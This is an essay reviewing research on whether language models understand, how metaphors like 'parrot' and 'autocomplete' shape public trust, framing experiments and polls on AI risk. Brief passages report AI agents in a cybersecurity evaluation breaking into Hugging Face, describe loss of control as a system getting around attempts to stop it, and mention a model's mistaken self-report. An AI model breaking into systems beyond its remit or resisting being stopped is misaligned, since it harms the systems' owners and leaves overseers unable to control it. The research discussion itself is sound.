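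In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues proposed treating understanding as a relation between a system and a target, both of which a claim should specify. "Does ChatGPT understand?" then becomes something like "Does this model, without search tools, understand how transparent bags work?" Keller and Eisenmann explain that the answer can still depend on what "understand" means. A system that passes every test meets a definition based on ability, but it may lack the accurate internal model that other definitions require.

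Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a definition of the second type, on which a system understands something if it contains an adequate internal model of it that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing itself, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current systems often meet this standard but usually fall short of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn does little to unify different facts.

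*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) argues that the debate has gone on for years without a criterion by which either side could lose, and proposes one based on betting. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that the bat in the window is an animal and, when asked differently, a 70% probability that it isn't. If it bought a $1 bet on each statement at those prices, it would pay $1.40 and get back $1, losing 40 cents whatever the bat was. Under this proposal, the harder it is for an opponent with limited computing power to find such sure losses, the better the model understands. A model can fail this test, which is a great advantage, but the test measures consistency, so someone who believed a carefully worked-out fantasy could pass it.

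Debunking works best against claims that a model is conscious. A person's report of pain is ordinarily good evidence of pain, but a language model has learned from countless such reports, which would explain why it can produce them even if it feels nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation plausibly competes with the explanation that the model is in pain. Claude's mistaken account of how it adds is another reason for caution about models' reports about themselves. The explanation from training removes one source of evidence for consciousness, but it isn't evidence against consciousness, because a conscious system trained on the same text might write the same reports. Better test scores don't help show that a model is conscious either, unless one already has a theory of which abilities require experience.

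## How descriptions of AI change beliefs and trust: surveys and experiments

Ted Chiang defended the blurry JPEG as a way to correct people's habit of treating chatbots as people. That defense holds only if people have this habit and a comparison can change what they believe. Researchers have surveyed Americans about how they picture AI and run experiments to test whether a description can change that picture.

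### What people compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month from May 2023 to August 2024, with some gaps. They asked for the best metaphor for how AI works and told participants that accuracy didn't matter. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same question, which left 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 types, which cover about 90% of the answers.

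| Share of answers | What people compared AI to |
| --- | --- |
| 10% each | A tool; a brain |
| 9% | A search engine |
| 8% each | An assistant; a robot |
| 7% | A computer |
| 5% each | A library; a force that will shape the future |
| 4% each | A genie; a mirror; a child |
| 3% each | Someone who combines materials into something new; a teacher |
| 2% each | A friend; a plant or other growing thing; an animal; an unexplored realm |
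| 1% each | A god; a character from folklore |
| 0.5% | A thief |

None of the four dismissive images forms its own type, though a few of the answers that Cheng and colleagues print come close. One person described AI as a computer predicting the next word, with "no understanding". Another wrote that it learns patterns in text and can "parrot back information", an answer that was grouped under animals, along with dogs that learn tricks. A third compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time because he has a lot to say but doesn't understand the context, which is fairly close to the bullshitter. Cheng and colleagues don't count such answers, but if they had been common, the program would probably have put them in their own group.

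Two of the types share an idea with the dismissive images. The mirror type includes answers about imitation, such as one that calls AI a mimic that knows which words go together but not what they mean. Answers of the other type, combining materials, compare AI to a painter or someone sewing a quilt. Like the parrot image, they describe AI as recombining existing material, but they aren't dismissive, since people don't usually think less of a quilt for being made from scraps. Both types became less common during the survey.

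To measure how human-like the metaphors were, the researchers used RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in blanks. For "AI is a teacher", they compared the probability that RoBERTa gives to "he" or "she" in place of "AI" with the probability it gives to "it":

score = log (P(he or she) / P(it))

If "he" and "she" had a combined probability of 6% and "it" had 2%, the score would be the logarithm of 3, which is above zero, so the metaphor would count as human-like. By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer.

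The researchers also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by comparing it with lists of words that people associate with those qualities. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. Scores for single answers can be odd ("Shoddy thief" scored as warm), so the averages over thousands of answers are more informative.

The habit that worried Chiang was therefore growing, but it wasn't the usual way to picture AI. Tools, search engines, computers and libraries made up 31% of the answers, while assistants, children, teachers and friends made up 17%. Critics were already using all four dismissive images when the survey began, yet people's metaphors moved in the other direction over the following months. The shift might have been larger without those images.

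Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but about two thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, a much larger share than among American adults generally, and few were over 65.

The survey also asked how much people trusted AI. Demographics, use of AI tools and the date together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor and the three scores raised this to 21%. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm or competent trusted it more, as did those who compared it to a god or a brain, while those who called it a thief trusted it less.

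These are correlations, and some people may call AI a friend because they already trust it. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so choosing a metaphor may have influenced their answers. People who pictured AI as more human did not always trust it more. Women and non-binary participants gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, while older participants gave more human-like metaphors than younger ones and trusted it more.

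### What people think happens when a chatbot answers

A metaphor is only indirect evidence of what someone believes about how a chatbot works. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults about this more directly, in a poll mainly about attitudes to AI. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes the poll's public data.

In the poll, 45% of respondents said that when someone gives an AI system a prompt, it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% said it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users answered almost the same way, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing next-word guessing, so using a chatbot apparently doesn't teach people how it works.

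People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write. The correct answer, that it read huge amounts of text, was chosen by 39%, while 33% thought that programmers had written rules for writing. When asked about AI "hallucinating", 51% knew it means making things up. Another 21% took the word literally and thought the AI creates images in its mind, which gives some support to the philosophers who want to replace the word. Slightly more non-users than users knew the right meaning (52% to 49%), but this difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for each group.

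The most common mistake in the poll was choosing the database or the script, as two thirds of respondents did. Both are more mechanical than a language model and imply that somebody wrote the answer in advance, so this mistake is quite different from treating a chatbot as a person. For these people, "it's autocomplete" would be new and mostly correct information. They would learn that the system composes each answer as it goes, so nobody may ever have checked it.

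*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who imagine a database are likely to trust a chatbot too much, because they think it retrieves verified facts. This is plausible, but the poll didn't test it. The database answer is less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply. Someone who has watched a chatbot list its sources has reason to think it looks things up, even though the model still writes the reply token by token.

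### Beasts, viruses and crime

The idea that a metaphor can change people's judgment owes much to experiments about crime. These experiments studied framing effects, which are changes in judgment that come from how someone describes a thing rather than from new facts about it. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 a year.

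The researchers then asked what Addison should do. Of the students who had read about a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms such as better schools. Earlier, 28 other people had said how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. All of them wanted to capture the beast, and to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading. So the students seem to have applied what they knew about beasts and viruses to crime. When the researchers asked what in the report had influenced them most, most students pointed to the statistics and only 3% to the metaphor.

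In a second experiment, the two versions differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was nearly as large, 71% to 54%. In a third, people gave a synonym for one of the two words before reading a report without either metaphor. Which word they were given made no difference to their proposals, which suggests that the word has an effect only when it describes crime.

In two further experiments, participants chose which issue they would investigate before giving advice. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of those who read "beast" chose the police or the prisons, against 22% of those who read "virus". The metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If they are right, an article that calls a chatbot a parrot at the start should influence readers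 more than one that does so at the end.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported a similar effect in later experiments where people chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own. Others then failed to find the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original studies had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced people. They also noted that the text in the one-word experiment was full of other metaphors, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened", which fits either a virus or a beast.

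Steen and colleagues therefore added a version in which crime was simply "a problem", and wrote a second set of texts without the supporting metaphors. In their first two experiments, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, they also asked for people's preferences before and after reading. Readers in both countries moved towards enforcement by about the same amount whichever version they had read. The shift apparently came from reading about rising crime rather than from the metaphor.

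Steen and colleagues' first three experiments had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 967, and ran a fourth experiment with 1,026. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were about enforcement.

| Crime is a… | Average number of enforcement policies in the top two | Share who ranked an enforcement policy first |
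| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | 1.10 | 56% |
| Beast | 1.05 | 53% |
| Virus | 1.09 | 55% |

If anything, people given the beast metaphor supported enforcement slightly less than those given the virus metaphor, but the differences are well within what chance would produce.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied with new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They found that opinion about crime had shifted since their early work, and argued that researchers need to know how people currently see the policy options before they can measure what a metaphor adds. With updated materials, they again found that the metaphors influenced people's reasoning.

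This defense is reasonable, since a list of policies can't measure a shift between enforcement and reform if people no longer sort the policies that way. But it also means that the effect depends on the study's materials and when it is run. An effect that is 18 percentage points in one study and absent in a larger one isn't a safe basis for predicting how the word "parrot" affects someone's view of AI. The word could have no effect, or it could have a larger one than the crime metaphors did, because many people have weaker opinions about how AI works than about crime.

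### Three videos about language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, came closer to testing the autocomplete image. They made three videos of up to five minutes, with the same narrator and similar graphics, and assigned each participant to watch one or none.

The videos follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings, its purpose, and its beliefs and intentions. The "machines" video explains next-word prediction, including attention and sampling, and says that language models "simply predict what word comes next". The "tools" video covers uses for language models and tips on writing prompts. The "companions" video says that talking to one is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

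The first study, in November 2024, involved 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI. After watching the video, they rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The researchers grouped these capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological ones, based on how the ratings correlated.

| Capacities | Average rating after the companions video | Average rating in the other three groups |
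| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companions video raised the ratings for thought and emotion, even when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. The machines video, which explained that a language model predicts one word after another, didn't lower the ratings compared with seeing no video. The emotion ratings may have had too little room to fall, since people who hadn't watched the companions video gave an average of 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. That doesn't explain the result for thought, which included reasoning and memory, because those ratings were above the middle of the scale.

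The machines video, which explained next-word prediction, made people like language models more without changing what they thought the models could do. On another seven-point scale, viewers' overall feelings about language models averaged 4.98, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video. Viewers were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70).

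Chen and colleagues ran a second study in August 2025 to find out whether the videos affect how people use a chatbot's answers. The 604 participants answered eight factual questions, each with two options, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. With each question, they saw an answer attributed to "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance with GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong and, independently, half contained a contradiction, such as that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the authorities have banned diving there.

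The researchers measured reliance by how often participants chose the same option as Theta. They had expected the videos to change this, but overall reliance was about the same in every group.

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
| --- | --- |
| None | 76% |
| Machines | 75% |
| Tools | 74% |
| Companions | 77% |

Participants who had seen the machines video were less likely than the others to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. They agreed with 57% of its self-contradictory answers and 87% of its consistent ones, compared with 62% and 85% across all groups. The 62% includes the machines group, so the other three must have averaged about 64%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may help people stay alert to unreliable answers.

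This caution is useful because it applies only to answers that people have reason to suspect. But the effect is only about seven percentage points, and the study's answers contradicted themselves far more often than a real chatbot's usually do. Being suspicious of a contradiction also doesn't guarantee a better answer, since half of Theta's self-contradictory replies gave the right option. Across the groups, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), perhaps because the questions were about common misconceptions.

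### Neutral and dismissive explanations

The machines video contains most of what people mean by "autocomplete", but it isn't a dismissive image. It never says that language models understand nothing or are less capable than they seem, and it ends by saying that they are transforming society. To explain attention, it asks viewers to complete a sentence about their favorite summer activity and notice which words helped them, then says that attention in a language model "works similarly". Viewers could reasonably conclude that the model does something like what they just did, which may be one reason the video didn't lower the cognitive ratings.

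The study provides some evidence that a neutral explanation of next-word prediction doesn't make people think less of a language model's mental abilities. The autocomplete image usually combines that explanation with a dismissal, the "just" in "just autocomplete". The dismissal might lower people's opinion of those abilities, but the study didn't test it. A direct test would give one group the neutral explanation and another the same explanation with the dismissal added.

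Chen and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of a single video, so the study also doesn't show how long the effects last. People who follow the news hear chatbots described in conflicting ways for years. Repetition might strengthen an image, or competing descriptions might cancel its effect.

Experience with a system can weaken the effect of a description. In the second study, some participants rated mental capacities before answering the questions with Theta's help, and others did so afterward. In the group that watched the companions video, the average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 before using Theta's answers and 5.41 after. In the tools group, it fell from 5.33 to 4.79. Even without a metaphor, seeing a system contradict itself on half the questions evidently lowered people's opinion of it.

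For the ten capacities in both studies, the average cognitive rating fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while the average emotional rating hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. The drop fits the slight fall in competence that Cheng and colleagues found in people's metaphors over the preceding period. Language models improved a great deal in those years, so people's view of their competence didn't simply reflect what the models could do.

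### What a low expectation does

A description that lowers expectations of a chatbot can make it more appealing, even though a person who calls it a parrot presumably wants others to rely on it less. Cheng and colleagues observed a shift in metaphors towards a warmer and slightly less competent AI. They suggest that this may be connected with a preference, found in earlier research, for AI agents that seem less competent. A chatbot that fixes a spreadsheet may pleasantly surprise someone who expected a parrot, but someone who expected an all-knowing god will notice its first mistake.

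A description can also make people rate the same system more highly. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported in 2023 that giving people an idea of an AI before they use it, known as priming, can make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. They used a system made for the experiment, and people may be easier to influence about an unfamiliar program than about ChatGPT, which many have used. In Chen and colleagues' first study, the companions video made language models seem more human-like, but people who watched it trusted the models' output less than those who watched the tools video (4.31 against 4.77).

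## What dismissive images do to judgments of AI risk

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a parrot may worry about it less, or may use it more carefully. People who object to the dismissive images expect less worry, and blame the images for complacency about AI. Many who use the images expect more care, and add that a modest picture of AI keeps responsibility with the companies that sell it. The framing experiments on AI measured trust and beliefs about AI's mental abilities rather than fear, so they give little direct evidence for either side.

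### The complacency argument

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that language models understand nothing and write by making "statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Kelsey Piper replied in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She calls the claim that AI only predicts the next word "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for certain claims about climate change. Highbrow misinformation circulates among well-informed readers of respected publications. It is seldom false as worded, but most readers draw a false conclusion from it.

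The false conclusion here is that AI is nothing to worry about. Piper writes that if the claim were the whole truth, it would be a reason to dismiss both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings that AI systems might act against people's interests. She describes chatbots more accurately as machines for interpreting text and finding the response their creators will most approve of. She admits that this description is less catchy, and it is also less reassuring.

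Her examples show how far the image can mislead. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a base model, and it continued with an invented president who had resigned "under fire". Claude had found and installed GPT-2 on her laptop in less than five minutes, after she asked it for a base model. At the same time, Claude was modifying a video game for her. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it. Someone who expects every language model to behave like GPT-2 would not expect Claude to be able to do these things.

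Piper also says that the next-word claim is false of ChatGPT, which is harder to defend. One reader objected in the comments that language models predict tokens at every stage, and that later training only shifts the predictions. The reader is right about the form of the output, but this fits Piper's main charge that people mistake a true statement about form for a limit on what the system can do. Another reader agreed with her about parrots but complained that some people now treat the failure of that image as proof that superintelligence will arrive within ten years. Piper doesn't make that mistake, since she thinks one can give up the image and still doubt that AI will have dramatic effects on jobs.

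In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie suggest that the parrot image may lead people who know little about language models to underestimate the models and so become more vulnerable to the risks of using them. They add that the image might weaken the demand for regulation. They offer no data for either conjecture. They make a more secure conceptual point that a model's speech need not be worse than a person's, even if it is fundamentally different.

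Gyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that underestimating a system can be dangerous because many harms come from systems that work. Students hand in essays written by chatbots because the essays are often good enough. A government can use language models to monitor an ethnic minority only if the models can handle the minority's language, and Gyges quotes a report that China is using them this way. People who are sure the technology is useless have no reason to guard against such uses, and may wait for the hype to die down. Gyges also thinks that dismissing the technology hurts the critics' own cause, because anyone who has used a capable chatbot will stop listening to people who call it useless, even when they are right about biased training data or the concentration of power in a few companies.

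The people who use the parrot image most are seldom calm about AI, which counts against the argument that it makes people complacent. Emily Bender writes a newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, with the sociologist Alex Hanna and others. In 2026 it criticized the use of AI to process emergency calls in Seattle and urged patients not to let doctors record them. But an issue that February about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, called it "pure 'AI' hype" and asked whether agents are "really plotting our downfall". Bender and her co-writers are alarmed by some dangers and dismissive of others. If the image affects its users, it may change which dangers they take seriously.

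### The protection argument

Bender's case for deflating AI starts with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot. ELIZA did little more than turn statements into questions, such as "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw its rules would realize it understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and psychologists spoke of using it to make therapy more widely available. Bender attributes these reactions to people's reflex, described in the stochastic parrots paper, to imagine a writer behind any fluent text.

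A dismissive image might interrupt that reflex. The autocomplete comparison in Bergstrom and West's course could do this, because a student who learns that a chatbot produces plausible continuations has a reason to check them. A little evidence supports this idea. In the experiment with three videos, people who had watched an explanation of next-word prediction agreed somewhat less often with self-contradictory answers. But judging from the ELIZA story, an explanation may do less than its author hopes.

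Bender and Hanna extend the argument to hype in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to KPFA's *Hyping AI*, they reject the promise of ever greater convenience and the threat of a robot apocalypse as two versions of the same hype. Bender told KQED that people have used the term "artificial intelligence" since 1955 to raise money for "some magic do-everything technology". In her January 2026 article, she cites an estimate that the world invested $252.3 billion in AI in 2024, and argues that chatbots help to sell unrelated products that are also called AI.

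On this view, even a company's warning about its own product is a form of advertising. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She thinks they draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Companies do gain from sounding powerful, so outsiders should check what they claim. But we can't judge whether a claim is true from the motive behind it, and a company that exaggerates one danger may still be right about another.

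The last part of the protection argument is that officials find it harder to shift responsibility for decisions to a chatbot when everyone regards it as autocomplete. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public contracts to prevent corruption. Bender objects that such decisions almost certainly need judgment, and that the officials elected to exercise it are avoiding their duty.

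Hicks, Humphries and Slater think the word "hallucination" misleads policymakers and allows a company to blame the model. "Bullshit" directs attention to what the company designed the product to do, but "bullshitter" does this less well because it puts the blame on the chatbot.

A modest image doesn't always keep responsibility with companies, though. If a chatbot is just autocomplete, a company can say that users should have known better than to rely on it. Bender lists four ways software obscures responsibility, taken from a 1996 paper by Helen Nissenbaum. Two of them are licenses that deny liability and the habit of accepting bugs as normal, and a company could use "It only predicts words" to defend either. Responsibility doesn't require a modest image either, since we hold the owner of a dangerous dog responsible without pretending that the dog is a toy.

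### Which dangers come to mind

Each image makes some dangers easy to think of and gives no hint of others.

| Image | Dangers it suggests | Dangers it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parrot | Repeating stereotypes, abuse or private details from the training text | Finding a software flaw that nobody has described |
| Autocomplete | Plausible errors that a hurried user accepts | Long tasks in which nobody approves each step |
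| Blurry JPEG | Distorted facts, and copies of writers' and musicians' work | Anything a system does besides reproducing information |
| Bullshitter | Confident falsehoods, flattery and sales talk | Harm from correct answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack |

The dangers in the middle column are real, and several have already led to court cases or measurable errors. Nearly all of them come from the text a model produces, because somebody believes it, takes offense at it or owns the original. The usual remedies are to check the output, label it, correct biased data or pay the authors. Cyberattacks, autonomous action and loss of control call for different remedies, such as limiting which computers an agent can reach, watching what it does and making sure someone can stop it. A lawmaker who relied only on the four images might write sensible rules about accuracy and copyright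 but leave out the other dangers.

A lawmaker can also make the opposite mistake of trusting that AI systems work as their makers claim. Bender cites Deborah Raji and colleagues, who found that most AI studies and rules are based on this assumption. The group also collected documented failures, which show that many systems don't work as claimed. Such rules may protect people from a system that is too powerful while leaving them exposed to one that wrongly denies them a benefit. Using one picture for all AI systems is risky because some cause harm by failing and others by succeeding.

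### Harm without understanding

A program that tries passwords until one works gets into the account whether or not it understands what an account is. Similarly, an agent built on a language model writes commands for the surrounding software to run, and if those commands are right, the attack succeeds even if the model doesn't understand them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR.

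Whether a model understands can still matter indirectly, as a clue to what it will be able to do. If models could only repeat attacks described in their training data, defenders could prepare by fixing every known flaw. But whether models have this limit is a question about ability, and people can test it by giving models new systems to attack.

Loss of control requires a system that keeps steering toward some result and gets around attempts to stop it. Such a system doesn't need experience, or understanding in a demanding sense, either. A chess program does this on a very small scale when it blocks its opponent's plans, though it doesn't want to win. Whether language models will do it outside a game depends on what they have learned in training and what they have access to, and we can't learn either from the word "parrot".

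Bender's 2026 article supplies a principle for judging AI by its effects. She compares one critic's focus on what AI systems do to people, rather than on how engineers define them, with the cybernetician Stafford Beer's maxim "The purpose of a system is what it does". Bender applies the principle to surveillance and child welfare, but it fits an agent that breaks into a computer equally well. Someone who fully accepts the parrot image could even worry more about agents, because it would mean giving systems that understand nothing access to sensitive data such as hospital records.

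### What Americans say about AI and danger

Polls don't show that dismissive images have made Americans complacent about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 64% said that AI is developing too fast and 8% that it is developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

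In the same month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a Turkish report on the poll, reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned and 25% not concerned, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself as a threat.

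Survey evidence also gives little support to Kempt and Lavie's conjecture about regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Demand for regulation isn't weak, though it might have been stronger without the parrot image.

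A better test would compare each person's beliefs about what AI can do with how much that person worries about it. Most polls report only overall totals for each question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned about jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar mix. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024, and about one in four adults uses chatbots daily, yet more people expect AI to affect them badly than well. So Americans as a whole don't seem to need a low opinion of AI's usefulness to be suspicious of it, or the reverse.

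One poll does cross-tabulate two relevant answers, although they concern belief in danger and political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and listed AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with about 5% of the other voters. The published figures are rounded, so the true shares could easily be equal.

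This is a kind of complacency, but disbelief in AI's power can't explain it, because these voters already think AI may kill everyone. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives. If he is right, a more accurate image than the parrot might change what voters believe about AI without changing how they vote.

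None of these polls shows what effect the images have. If 10% of adults accepted the parrot image and only half of them were concerned about human survival, the total would still be 73% as long as 76% of the others were concerned. In the August 2025 poll, Americans answered questions about both how a chatbot answers a prompt and their attitudes to AI, so someone could compare how worried people were if they chose next-word guessing or a database. Education or politics might still explain any difference.

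Piper's argument is also mainly about readers of prestigious publications, a small group with outsized influence whose views are hard to infer from national polls. She believes that socialists, except those who work with data, mostly regard AI as empty hype. Democrats as a whole are more worried about AI than Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats said AI is developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The dismissive images may have affected the left, but they haven't made Democrats in general relaxed about AI.

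### Whether one worry crowds out another

Piper fears that talk of parrots distracts people from the dangers of AI that matter most, while Bender and Hanna fear that talk of extinction does. Only the second claim has had a large test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some from Britain.

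Some participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, and others read none. Each group that read headlines saw one kind: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each type of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

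The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how these ratings differed from those of the group that saw no headlines.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
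| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction, but it falls just short of significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

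This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time and may have to drop one subject to take up another. It also doesn't test Piper's fear, because Hoes and Gilardi showed nobody a headline that called AI a parrot. Their results make it plausible that a headline can change how capable AI seems of causing a catastrophe, but a dismissive headline might not have an equal effect in the other direction.

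Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this. Critics who call chatbots parrots usually talk about nearby harms too, so their campaigns may increase the demand for regulation even if the parrot image on its own would reduce it.
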